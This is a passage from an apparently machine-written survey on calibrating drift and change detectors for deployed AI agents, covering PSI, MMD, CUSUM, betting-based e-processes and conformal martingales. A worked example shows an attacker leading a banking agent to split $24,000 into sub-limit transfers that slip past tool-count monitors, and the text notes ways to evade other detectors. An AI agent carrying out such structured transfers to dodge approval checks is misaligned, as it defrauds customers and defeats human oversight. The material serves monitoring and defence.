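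| 500 | below 0.01% | below 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

With 50 borrowers in ten categories, a bank would get the signal to rebuild its model almost one time in four when nothing had changed. Potgieter and colleagues also count the low rates for 500 borrowers as a failure, because the moderate shift goes undetected. That is more debatable, since it depends on whether a bank should rebuild its model after a shift of that size. In a large sample, PSI settles close to its true value of 0.1, so it should not reach 0.25.

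Tests that account for sample size have the opposite problem, because with enough data they can detect changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues consider a bank whose customers were 50% men at development and 50.5% at review, with 100,000 customers in the review sample. A KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur by chance only 0.15% of the time. They argue that most practitioners would not call that attribute unstable.

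Du Pisanie and colleagues also suggest measuring the size of the change. One of their measures, overlap, takes the smaller of the baseline and recent shares in each category and adds them up. For the agent it is 55% + 20% + 10% = 85%, so 15% of the calls would have to switch tools to restore the baseline mix. Another measure divides each category's change by the baseline standard deviation, √(q(1 − q)), and takes an average weighted by q. This average is 0.01 for the bank's customers and 0.30 for the agent. They recommend treating values above 0.1 as practically significant, so the agent's change counts as significant by this rule of thumb even though the same window passes the PSI rule.

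Potgieter and colleagues test whether any category's share has moved by more than a tolerance δ, chosen in advance. Suppose the agent's operator will tolerate a change of five percentage points in any category. Even under the combination of changes within that limit that makes a large chi-squared value most likely, a value of 21.4 or more would occur only about 4% of the time. The window is therefore fairly good evidence that the change exceeds the tolerance, though a probability of 4% is much weaker evidence than one of 1 in 45,000.

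Choosing δ is difficult. Potgieter and colleagues recommend making it proportional to the sampling error, but then the tolerance shrinks as the sample grows. With the settings from their bank examples, δ for the sample of 100,000 customers would be about 0.11 percentage points. The change from 50% to 50.5% would fall in the red zone, which means rebuilding the model. An operator who wants to ignore harmless changes should fix δ in percentage points, based on how much harm a change could do.

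A simpler approach is to require both a large change and a small p-value. When RiskGate checks for bias, it compares the share of transactions blocked in one customer group with the share blocked among everyone else, and it raises an alert only if the gap exceeds 25 percentage points and the p-value is below 5%. Other designs use no statistical calibration. Basir, for example, suggests using the Jensen-Shannon divergence to track how predictions for a demographic group change, with a threshold set by policy. If that threshold were the same for every group, the smallest groups would have the most false alarms.

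### Calibrating a threshold by simulation

An operator can also find a threshold by simulating an agent whose behaviour never changes. RiskGate draws 5,000 artificial windows from the baseline shares, each as long as a real one (200 calls for tool use), and calculates the KL divergence of each window from the baseline. It sets the threshold at the value that only 0.5% of these divergences exceed. du Pisanie and colleagues describe the same procedure for stability measures in general. The simulation works even when some categories are too rare for the chi-squared approximation.

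For common categories, the chi-squared approximation can be used to check the simulation. If nothing has changed, 2 × (number of calls) × ln 2 × (KL in bits) approximately follows the chi-squared distribution. With three categories, 0.5% of values exceed 10.6. For 200 calls, the simulation should therefore give a threshold of 10.6 / (2 × 200 × 0.693), or about 0.038 bits.

Marín and Chaudhary use a threshold of 0.085 bits in their worked example, which has three types of tool. If the window really contains 200 calls, an unchanged agent would cross that threshold about once in 130,000 windows instead of once in 200. The agent's window in this section, at 0.072 bits, would trigger an alarm with a threshold of 0.038 but not with 0.085. The random error in 5,000 simulations is far too small to explain the difference between the two thresholds. A threshold of 0.085 would be about right for a window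 of 90 calls, or for 200 calls divided among ten types of tool, so it may come from a different configuration.

The simulation also assumes that the baseline shares are exact, but the operator usually estimates them from a limited number of requests. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) gives a version of the PSI test for this case. With n observations in the window and m in the baseline, the operator divides PSI by (1/n + 1/m) and compares the result with the chi-squared distribution. If the baseline in the example also came from 200 calls, the result would be 0.097 / 0.01 = 9.7. An unchanged agent would match or exceed that value about 0.8% of the time, so a test at the 0.5% level would no longer flag the window.

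Sampling error in the baseline can greatly increase false alarms. If the system relied only on the 100 baseline calls in RiskGate's worked example, the combined sampling variance for a 200-call window would be three times what the simulation assumes. A correctly calculated 0.5% threshold would then produce false alarms in about 17% of windows, averaged over the baselines the operator might have collected. If the baseline happened to be unrepresentative, false alarms would keep recurring.

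### Several channels and dependent requests

RiskGate monitors two channels, transaction outcomes and tool calls, and raises an alarm if either crosses its threshold. If each channel had a 1% false-alarm rate and the two were independent, the combined rate would be 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. RiskGate uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 1% rate by the number of tests, giving each channel a limit of 0.5%. This keeps the combined rate at or below 1% however the channels are related, as long as each channel's actual rate is no higher than 0.5%.

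The Šidák correction is slightly less strict than Bonferroni, but it guarantees the combined rate only if the tests are independent. For two channels it permits 0.501% each instead of 0.5%, so the choice hardly matters here. The number of tests has a much larger effect. If RiskGate compared five customer groups at 5% each without a correction, it would have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. Bonferroni lowers the limit to 1% per group. RiskGate sets separate false-alarm limits for its drift and bias detectors, so their combined rate can be higher than either limit. All these rates are for a single check, and repeated checks make a false alarm more likely.

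Dependence between requests is harder to handle. An agent may retry a failed call, and a customer may ask five related questions in a row. Two hundred such calls contain less information than 200 independent ones. Marín and Chaudhary give a formula for the effective sample size:

effective n = n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between each outcome and the next. Suppose each of the agent's calls has a one-in-three chance of repeating the previous call and is otherwise a fresh draw from the baseline. Then ρ is 1/3, and the 200 calls carry as much information as 100 independent ones. We should therefore halve the example's chi-squared value to 10.7, which is just above the 0.5% threshold of 10.6. Without this adjustment, a test meant to raise false alarms in 0.5% of windows would raise them in about 7%.

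RiskGate offers this correction only as an option in its bias test, and the formula considers only neighbouring requests. Marín and Chaudhary say that a block bootstrap would be more rigorous, as it resamples whole runs of consecutive requests and keeps the dependence within each run. RiskGate's KL threshold still comes from simulated windows of independent calls, so dependence in live traffic would raise the false-alarm rate. MI9 bases its thresholds on how much past windows have varied, which captures some dependence in real traffic, but any drift in those windows could make the thresholds too loose.

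### Distances between texts

To compare answers by meaning, an operator can use their embeddings, but these have too many dimensions for a table of counts. One option is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) calculates from the similarities between pairs of embeddings:

MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the baseline − 2 × average similarity between the two

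If all three average similarities are 0.8, the result is 0. If the average similarity between the two sets falls to 0.6, the result is 0.4. The similarity of two embeddings a distance d apart is exp(−d² / 2σ²), where σ² is the median squared distance in a pooled sample. Identical embeddings have a similarity of 1, and two at the median distance have a similarity of 0.61.

A permutation test can supply the threshold. The operator pools the recent and baseline texts, shuffles their labels, and recalculates MMD, perhaps 1,000 times. For a 5% test, the threshold is the value that 5% of the shuffled results exceed. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) explains that this controls the false-alarm rate at any sample size, provided the texts are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information when nothing has changed.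 Texts from the same conversation may break this condition. Embeddings of individual tokens (word fragments) are worse because, as *ASK-NN* (2026) points out, neighbouring tokens depend strongly on each other. Using one embedding per answer is therefore safer than treating every token as a separate observation.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* uses MMD alongside KS because the content of texts can change while the distribution of their safety scores stays the same. *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* (2026) notes that even a perfect comparison of embeddings can miss a change in the texts, because different texts can have the same embedding. In its experiment on oncology notes, with 1,500 observations, kernel tests on embeddings detected a real difference about 83% of the time. When there was no difference, they reported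 one in just under 6% of trials, close to the intended 5%.

The operator can run the same comparison on incoming requests. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) uses it to look for people who send many plausible queries to copy a model. No single query needs to look suspicious, so the detector compares a whole window of queries with harmless traffic. The result also helps the operator interpret a change in the answers, because behavioural drift is the more likely explanation if the requests have not shifted.

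### Matching the calibration to the monitor

A simpler measure for embeddings compares only their averages. In *Recursive Governance*, Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) apply it to an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Their example is an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications but begins to do so for different reasons, which a test on approvals alone would miss. They acknowledge that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so they treat a shift as a reason for review.

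The baseline, called the Golden Path, is the average embedding of reasoning samples collected during validation. For agents in the top risk tier, the method requires at least 500 of these samples and compares their average with that of the latest 100 production samples. The drift signal is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two averages. This measure can miss changes that cancel out. If half of the agent's reasoning moves in one direction and half moves equally far in the opposite direction, the average does not change. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such a change because it compares individual embeddings.

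One way to set the threshold is to repeatedly split the 500 validation samples in half and measure the distance between the halves' averages. In a simulation by Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj, an unchanged top-tier agent crossed a threshold set this way about 90% of the time, although the threshold was meant to give 5% false alarms.

The cause is a mismatch in sample sizes. The variance of an average of n samples is proportional to 1/n. Calibration compares two halves of 250 samples each, so the combined variance is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008. Production compares 500 samples with 100, so the combined variance is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012. Chance alone therefore makes the production distance about 1.5 times as large as the calibration distance.

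A factor of 1.5 causes so many false alarms because the simulated embeddings have 128 dimensions. The distance adds up small random errors from all of them, and the sum varies little from one window to the next. The 5% threshold is only about 1.2 times the average calibration distance, so most production windows exceed it. With two dimensions, the same mismatch would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14%. Real embeddings often vary mainly along a few directions, so the false-alarm rate in practice may be lower than 90%.

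A matched bootstrap sets the alarm threshold by imitating the production comparison. The operator draws 500 validation samples with replacement to make a mock baseline, separately draws 100 to make a mock production window, and measures the distance between their averages. The operator repeats this 1,000 times. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is the distance that 5% of the repetitions exceed.

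Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj tested this on 17 simulated agents, ten unchanged and seven with added drift. The unchanged agents scored about 0.6 to 0.9 times their thresholds, and the drifted agents scored 3.3 to 8.3 times theirs. The correction also worked in the lowest tier, where the mismatch runs the other way because the baseline has only 50 samples. There, splitting the samples gave a threshold of 0.126 instead of about 0.052, and one drifted agent received only a mild warning.

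The simulation is convincing evidence for matching the sample sizes, which also follows from the mathematics, but it provides much less evidence about detecting drift in real agents. It used random vectors as embeddings, involved no language model, and added a large drift. A real agent might drift more gradually, and its requests might depend on one another. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that their bootstrap assumes exchangeable samples and could set the threshold too low if the samples are not exchangeable.

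### A fraud that tool counts miss

Even a well-calibrated test can detect only changes in what it measures. In a worked example from Marín and Chaudhary, an agent's first 100 calls are 70 balance checks, 20 transfers and 10 account changes. Any transfer of $5,000 or more needs a second person's approval. An attacker then gets the agent to make five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination within 30 minutes, which moves $24,000 without reaching the approval limit. This type of fraud is known as structuring.

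Marín and Chaudhary calculate that the KL divergence reaches only about 0.002 bits. Adding five transfers to the original 100 calls gives about 0.005 bits, still far below both the published threshold of 0.085 and the recalculated one of 0.038. An agent that has made 20 transfers in 100 calls can make five more without changing its tool mix much.

In RiskGate's worked example, which was not tested on real payments, only a rule about sequences stops the fraud. The rule applies when three or more transfers go to the same destination, each is below the approval limit, and their total reaches that limit. The fifth transfer passes every check on individual requests, but the sequence rule blocks it. As the rule is written, the first two transfers would total $9,600 and the third would meet every condition, so a system that checked after each transfer could intervene earlier.

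MI9 handles sequences with finite-state machines, which track an agent's progress through a defined pattern. In one example, a bank transfer puts the machine into a "pending approval" state. If a manager does not approve the transfer within 60 seconds, the machine reports a violation. These rules can catch a violation the first time it happens, without a baseline or a large window, but someone has to describe the pattern in advance.

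A statistical test would also have detected the fraud if the operator had used different categories. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that their tool counts don't include amounts or destinations. Suppose the operator had also tracked transfers just below the approval limit, and these normally made up 1% of all transfers. If transfers were independent, the chance of five or more among 25 would be roughly 1 in 220,000. But an attacker who knew about that category could choose smaller amounts or spread the transfers over several destinations.

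## Accumulating evidence one request at a time

RiskGate limits each of its drift tests to a 0.5% false-alarm rate, but the chance of at least one false alarm grows if an operator runs such a test every day. If the system never changes and the daily windows are independent, that chance is 1 − 0.995ⁿ after n days, or 14% after a month and 84% after a year. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it is 79% after a month.

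Pooling all the data since launch and retesting the pool each day slows the build-up of false alarms but does not stop it. If the daily batches are equal in size, a 5% test has about a 19% chance of a false alarm within ten days and 37% within 100. Any fixed threshold, however strict, will eventually produce a false alarm, because the largest chance deviations of an average, measured in standard errors, grow without limit, though very slowly (the law of the iterated logarithm).

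Sequential methods are designed for monitoring that has no planned end. They update a running total after every request and account for continual checking of that total.

### False alarms and delay

The average time to false alarm is the average number of requests before the first alarm when behaviour never changes. For the daily 0.5% test, the equivalent is 200 days. The detection delay is the number of requests between a change and the alarm. This delay can depend on when the change happens and what came just before it, so theorists usually study the worst case.

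Lowering the threshold shortens the detection delay but makes false alarms more frequent. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows this with simulated measurements whose average moves from 0 to 0.1 after 500 observations. The standard deviation is 1, so the shift is invisible in a plot of the data. With a threshold of 2, the running total detected the change 60 observations after it occurred. A threshold of 1 would have produced a false alarm at observation 112.

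Those figures come from a single run, in which the delay of 60 was shorter than average. By a standard approximation, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 increases the average time to false alarm from about 190 observations to about 1,000, and the average delay from about 90 to about 250. The trade-off improves at higher thresholds, because the time to false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold while the delay grows roughly in proportion to it.

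### CUSUM

The running total in that example is a CUSUM (cumulative sum), a method E. S. Page published in 1954. Suppose a system violates a policy in 2% of requests, and its operator wants to know if the rate rises to 4%.

A violation is twice as likely at a 4% rate as at 2%, so its likelihood ratio is 2. A clean request has a likelihood ratio of 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. If requests are independent, the operator can multiply their ratios to combine the evidence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each violation adds ln 2 = 0.693 to the total and each clean request subtracts 0.0206.

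About 34 clean requests therefore cancel one violation. At the 2% rate there are 49 clean requests for every violation, and the total tends to fall. At 4% there are only 24, and it tends to rise. The average changes per request are:

before: 0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.0206 = −0.0063

after: 0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206 = +0.0079

A total that runs from launch would be slow to detect a late change. After 10,000 requests at 2%, it would stand at about −63, and it would need another 8,000 requests at 4% just to get back to zero. CUSUM avoids this by measuring how far the total has risen above its lowest point so far. In practice, the operator never lets the total fall below zero:

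new total = max(0, old total + evidence from the latest request)

This is equivalent to trying every possible starting point for the change and using the one that best fits the data. The operator raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

Cao (2026) proves in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* that a threshold of ln A gives an average of at least A requests before a false alarm. For A = 100,000, the threshold is 11.5. After the change, the total rises by 0.0079 per request, so reaching the threshold takes about 11.5 / 0.0079, or 1,450 requests. This first-order estimate ignores the total's starting position and how far it overshoots the threshold.

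The average rise of 0.0079 is the KL divergence of the new rate from the old one, in natural-log units. The general formula is

delay ≈ ln A / KL

According to a theorem that Xie and colleagues credit to Lai, no other method with the same limit on false alarms can achieve a shorter worst-case delay, to first order, when A is large. The formula also shows that making A ten times larger, which makes false alarms rarer, adds only about 290 requests to the delay.

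Small shifts take many requests to detect. Each row below uses a CUSUM designed for that row's new rate, with a baseline of 2% and a threshold of 11.5.

| New rate | Each violation adds | Each clean request subtracts | First-order delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.386 | 0.0632 | 220 requests |
| 4% | 0.693 | 0.0206 | 1,450 requests |
| 3% | 0.405 | 0.0103 | 5,200 requests |
| 2.5% | 0.223 | 0.0051 | 19,500 requests |

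Halving the size of the rise nearly quadruples the delay. Designing the CUSUM for the wrong rate can lengthen it even more. When the CUSUM is designed for 4%, its total tends to rise only if the true rate is above 2.9%. If the rate rose to 2.5%, the total would still tend to fall, and chance would take about 100,000 requests on average to push it over the threshold.

The guarantee of 100,000 requests is also very conservative. If the baseline rate is exactly 2% and requests are independent, false alarms at a threshold of 11.5 are about 20 million requests apart on average. An operator who trusted those assumptions could lower the threshold to about 6.2, which would still give an average of 100,000 requests between false alarms and would cut the detection delay to about 700 requests. But if the baseline rate were 2.5%, the lower threshold would give a false alarm about every 10,000 requests,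 compared with about every 100,000 at the higher threshold. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, recommend the conservative threshold when the operator cannot model normal behaviour well.

CUSUM could have made better use of the spot checks on the real advisory chatbot, whose team reviewed 50 answers a day. With the same threshold of 11.5, it would detect a sudden jump in the hallucination rate from 3.2% to 7.1% after about 630 reviewed answers, or 13 days, by a first-order estimate. The actual rise was spread over six weeks, so detection would probably have taken longer, but the team would not have needed to review more answers per day.

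### EWMA, Page-Hinkley and ADWIN

Three other methods are common in monitoring software, and they differ mainly in what the operator has to specify beforehand.

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) is a running average that gradually forgets old requests:

new average = w × latest value + (1 − w) × old average

With w = 0.001, a request loses half its weight after about 690 more requests. EWMA is simple, and the operator does not have to specify what the behaviour will change to. But to set an alarm limit, the operator must know how much the average normally varies. With this w, its standard deviation is about 0.3 percentage points for independent requests with a 2% violation rate. A smaller w is better for detecting small, lasting changes but responds more slowly to big ones.

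Page-Hinkley adds up how far each value exceeds the average so far, after subtracting a small tolerance. Like CUSUM, it raises an alarm when this sum rises far enough above its lowest point. It relies on the change appearing in the average and on the operator being able to choose a sensible tolerance and threshold. If the average were held at 2% and the tolerance set to 0.89 percentage points, Page-Hinkley would be the CUSUM from the example on a different scale. The usual form, though, includes recent requests in the average, so a slow drift gradually raises the baseline.

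ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent values and compares the older part with the newer part at many possible dividing points. If the two averages differ by more than chance would explain, ADWIN signals a change and discards the older part. The operator does not have to set a baseline rate or a fixed window length. ADWIN assumes that the values are independent and lie in a known range, such as 0 to 1. The simplest version makes no allowance for rare events and can need more than 20,000 recent requests to detect a rise from 2% to 4%. Versions that use the observed variance need far fewer. Because ADWIN discards old data, the operator should keep a separate record of the accepted baseline.

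### Betting against "nothing has changed"

CUSUM's likelihood ratios can also be read as payouts in a betting game. A bettor starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the violation rate is at most 2%. Each violation doubles her money, and each clean request multiplies it by 0.96/0.98. If the rate is exactly 2%, the game is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1. She can expect to make money only if the rate is higher, so large winnings are evidence that the rate has risen above 2%.

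Her wealth is an e-process, a quantity that is never negative and, if nothing has changed, averages at most 1 no matter when the operator stops. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain that this evidence remains valid under continuous monitoring, even if the analyst stops or continues for reasons unrelated to the original plan.

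The alarm threshold comes from Ville's inequality. If nothing has changed, the chance that the bettor's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose she stops as soon as she has $20. The game gives her no advantage, so her average final wealth cannot exceed the $1 she started with. If she reached $20 more than 5% of the time, the average would be above $1. A threshold of 20 therefore limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%, and a threshold of 100 limits it to 1%.

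This is a much stronger guarantee than a long average time to false alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) point out in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that no method can have both a finite average time to false alarm and a false-alarm probability below 1. If the average is finite, a false alarm is certain to happen eventually.

The stronger promise can make detection very slow. The logarithm of the bettor's wealth is the running total since launch, so after 10,000 quiet requests she is almost broke and can take thousands more to recover. Shin and colleagues solve this by adding a new bettor with $1 at every request. The logarithm of the richest bettor's wealth is then the CUSUM total. The sum of all the bettors' wealth is the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic. This sum is always at least as large as the richest bettor's wealth, so at the same threshold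 it never raises the alarm later than CUSUM does.

The false-alarm guarantee has a short proof. If nothing has changed, the bettors' combined wealth at the alarm cannot, on average, exceed the total they have staked, which is $1 per request. That wealth is at least A dollars, so the average number of requests before a false alarm must be at least A.

An operator who wants to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm can give later bettors smaller stakes, so that all the stakes total at most $1. With suitable stakes, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas obtain a detection delay that grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, whereas a single bettor's delay can grow in proportion to that time.

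A bad method can also meet the target for average time to a false alarm. Cao constructs one that raises an alarm at the first request in most runs, but takes so long to raise one in the others that its average still meets the target. CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts do not have this flaw when the operator uses the conservative threshold. With A = 100,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 requests is at most 1%.

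Betting also works when the new violation rate is unknown. The operator can run separate bets designed for rates of 2.5%, 3% and 4%, and raise an alarm when their average wealth reaches A. The guarantee still holds because an average of fair bets is fair. If the rate rises to 4%, the bet designed for 4% might have to reach 3A alone, which adds ln 3 to its log threshold and about 140 requests to the delay. Using the most successful bet instead of the average would not be safe at the same threshold, because with more bets it is more likely that one reaches A by chance.

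### Conformal martingales

All of these bets require a known baseline rate, but an operator usually cannot write down the distribution of normal data for text embeddings or complex agent logs. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) notes that CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts make very strong assumptions about the data both before and after a change.

Conformal martingales replace these assumptions with exchangeability, the condition that permutation tests also rely on. (A martingale is a record of wealth in a fair game.) The method has three steps:

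1. Give each request a strangeness score, such as its distance from the most similar earlier request.
2. Calculate its conformal p-value, which is the share of scores so far that are at least as strange, with ties broken at random. If a new request is the second strangest of 100, its p-value is about 0.02.
3. Bet on the p-values. If the requests are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so nobody can expect to make money by predicting them.

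*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a bet that multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε can be −1, 0 or 1. When ε = −1, she is betting on small p-values. A p-value of 0.02 multiplies her wealth by 1.48, while a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If the p-values are evenly spread, the average multiplier is 1, so the game is fair and Ville's inequality applies. *WATCH* divides the wealth among the three values of ε and moves it between them over time, which lets the bettor respond to unusually small or unusually large p-values.

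*Retrain or not retrain* (2021) suggests retraining a model when a conformal martingale crosses a threshold. In one of the paper's experiments, three such martingales began to climb soon after the data changed and reached about 10⁷⁰. The martingale grew fastest for the model whose accuracy the change had reduced most, but this does not mean that a martingale's size measures harm.

Conformal martingales, like a single bettor, are slow to detect late changes. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that the delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change, and they fix this by restarting the bets at every request. In a simulation where the mean of a normal distribution rose by 1.2 standard deviations, restarting made detection up to about 350 times faster, with the biggest gains for changes that came latest.

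Early changes are hard to detect for a different reason. New requests join the pool that later requests are compared with, so changed behaviour soon stops looking strange. If a system changes after 50 requests, most of the pool will come from the changed system by request 101. The choice of score also matters, because reducing a text to a single number can discard evidence and slow detection, as Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove.

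### Harmless input drift and harmful change

A standard conformal martingale can raise an alarm at any departure from exchangeability, including harmless input drift. Whether drift is harmful cannot be judged from its size. Cao trained an income-prediction model on census data from California and applied it to other parts of the United States. The average inputs from Washington, DC, and from South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the model's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

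WATCH is meant to distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis. If the hospital starts to see more young adults, a group the training data covers well, the operator should not need an alarm. An alarm should go off if patients arrive who are much older than any in the training data, or if a new microbial strain appears that is especially severe in children.

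WATCH runs two martingales in parallel. The first tracks only inputs, such as patients' ages. The main one tracks prediction errors, so it needs each patient's true outcome. When the input martingale crosses its threshold, WATCH trains a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones and uses the result to reweight the old data. If patients in their twenties were 10% of the old data and are 20% of the new, each of their old errors counts twice. The main martingale then tests whether new errors are unusual for the new mix of patients.

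| Input martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | No alarm | Mild input drift, which reweighting can handle |
| Rises | Alarm | Input drift too extreme for reweighting |
| Stays low | Alarm | The relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed |

The second row is ambiguous. If older patients arrive at the same time as a new strain, both martingales can rise, and WATCH will attribute the alarm to extreme input drift. An operator should treat the diagnosis as a guide to what to investigate first.

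Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on real datasets with simulated shifts. In one test on medical-spending data, they changed the mix of people after 500 of 3,000 cases. The model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least as often as intended, so the shift was harmless. The standard martingale raised an alarm anyway, but WATCH did not. On images with brightness corruption, WATCH raised an alarm when the corruption was severe but not when it was mild.

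They also compared how quickly WATCH and an earlier method, which tracks how often prediction intervals miss the true value, detect harmful changes. The table gives the average delay over 200 runs, measured in number of cases.

| Dataset | Limit on ever raising a false alarm: WATCH, earlier method | Limit on average time to false alarm: WATCH, earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116, 537 | 102, 111 |
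| Bike sharing | 190, 603 | 156, 154 |
| Superconductors | 173, 803 | 143, 193 |

WATCH was more than three times as fast when both methods had to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Most of that advantage disappeared when they only had to control the average time to a false alarm, and on the bike-sharing data there was no real difference. Prinster and colleagues describe WATCH as significantly faster under both criteria, which the bike-sharing result does not support.

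The false-alarm guarantee requires the estimated weights to be correct, so an alarm can also mean that the classifier misjudged the input drift. Earlier versions of the paper also left out an assumption the main theorem needs, that each new observation is independent of the order of past observations once their values are known. Prinster and colleagues corrected this and gave a counterexample to the original theorem. They say the experiments are unaffected because the assumption holds in the setting they tested.

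The evidence for WATCH comes from experiments on predictive models for tables and images, where outcomes were available immediately. None of the experiments involved monitoring a language model or live traffic. An operator who gets labels quickly and cares only about the error rate could use a simpler method and bet directly that the rate has passed an acceptable limit. Cao does this, and treats any input drift that keeps the error rate below the limit as harmless.

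### Monitoring within one answer

Researchers also use sequential methods to catch a bad answer while a language model is still writing it. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) monitor the steps within one answer or conversation rather than changes in a system's behaviour over months.

In Schirmer and colleagues' design, a second model scores the output after each step. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold, and the operator can then stop the answer or send it to a person. The researchers choose the threshold using labelled past outputs. With 199 safe examples and a 5% limit on false alarms, their simpler rule would choose the highest threshold that flags no more than nine of them. A stricter version adds a margin in case the examples are unrepresentative.

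The e-valuator method combines the scores from all steps into an e-process. One test compared it with a fixed threshold on maths problems attempted by Claude Haiku 4.5, which got 90% of them right, and by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which got 26% right. The e-valuator monitors caught more wrong solutions overall, but caught them later. The fixed threshold usually raised its alarm about halfway through a wrong solution.

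The version of e-valuator that relies on Ville's inequality exceeded its false-alarm limit on the Mistral solutions when that limit was 5% or 10%. Ville's inequality applies to a fair bet, but e-valuator has to estimate the likelihood ratios with trained classifiers. If the estimates are wrong, the bet may not be fair.

The quality of the scores affected detection more than the choice of monitor did. When Schirmer and colleagues allowed about 30% false alarms on the Mistral solutions, monitors that used a specialised scoring model caught more than 90% of the wrong ones, while those that used Mistral's own confidence in its words caught about half. On conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, a general safety classifier provided the scores, and every monitor caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations.

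These results don't show that fixed thresholds are better for detecting drift, because each answer had a beginning and an end, and the researchers had labelled examples of both good and bad ones. The two kinds of monitoring work well together, though. If a monitor flags 5% of safe answers, a chatbot that gives 12,000 safe answers a day will produce about 600 false alarms. An operator can feed each flag into a CUSUM and look for a lasting rise in the rate of flags. This would also help protect the monitor, because its false-alarm limit depends on new outputs resembling the ones used to set the threshold.

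### Dependent requests and unfamiliar changes

Dependence between requests causes extra false alarms in CUSUM, as it does in window tests. Suppose the overall violation rate is 2%, but a request straight after a violation has a 20% chance of being a violation too. The average multiplier in the betting game for that request is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.98, or about 1.18, so the bettor can expect an 18% profit even though the system's behaviour hasn't changed.

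With a CUSUM threshold of 11.5, this clustering reduces the average time to false alarm from about 20 million requests to roughly half a million. With a threshold of 6.2, it falls from 100,000 requests to about 17,000. The higher threshold therefore gives some protection against dependence, but the formal guarantee no longer holds.

One remedy is to judge each request against what would be expected given the recent ones. A violation that follows another would then be compared with the 20% rate instead of the 2% rate, and would count as weaker evidence of change. Xie and colleagues describe a general CUSUM that uses these conditional likelihood ratios. Its delay is still approximately ln A divided by the average evidence per request. However, the operator has to model how requests depend on earlier ones. Combining each conversation into a single observation is simpler, but the operator then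 has to wait for the conversation to end.

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026), a short discussion paper by one of the survey's authors, applies these ideas to language models. Xie argues that exchangeability is hard to justify once users react to earlier answers, tools feed results back into the system and document collections change. This is a serious problem for conformal martingales, which could raise an alarm about ordinary conversation patterns. Xie proposes recording each prompt, response and piece of feedback together, calculating a score from them, and looking for changes in how that score depends on the past. The paper contains no experiments, so it proposes this monitoring without showing that it works.

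Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, offer a method for detecting change when the operator knows neither the old behaviour nor the new. One of their examples is a change in a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of the next event depends on the current one. An agent's sequence of tool calls could be modelled this way, although they prove their results for idealised processes, not agents.

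Behaviour may also keep changing after the first shift. The advisory chatbot's hallucination rate rose over three index rebuilds, so no single new rate would have described its behaviour. The false-alarm guarantee that Shin and colleagues prove does not depend on what happens after a change. Predicting the wrong kind of change may therefore delay or prevent detection, but it will not cause more false alarms.

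## Monitoring when correct answers arrive late or never

A CUSUM that tracks errors can update only when somebody knows whether an output was wrong. For many systems, finding out takes weeks, and for some outputs nobody ever does. In the meantime, an operator has to rely on indirect signals, machine-made labels or a few human reviews.

### How long labels take

Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured the delay on a real fraud-detection system. Only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, and 30% within a day. Most were blocked within a week to ten days, but cardholders reported some frauds weeks later.

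Correct answers arrive more slowly in credit. Under one approach in the Basel banking standards from the Bank for International Settlements, a loan is in default when a payment is more than 90 days late. A loan made today therefore can't produce a default label for at least three months. For corporate borrowers, the standards define the probability of default over one year, so a bank needs a year to check such a prediction fully.

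Recent data can look reassuring because many frauds have not been confirmed yet. Yesterday's count of confirmed frauds will be only about 30% of its eventual total, so fraud will seem to have fallen by 70% even if the number of compromised cards is steady. It is safer to compare yesterday's count with earlier days' counts as they stood after one day, although this fails if investigators become faster or slower.

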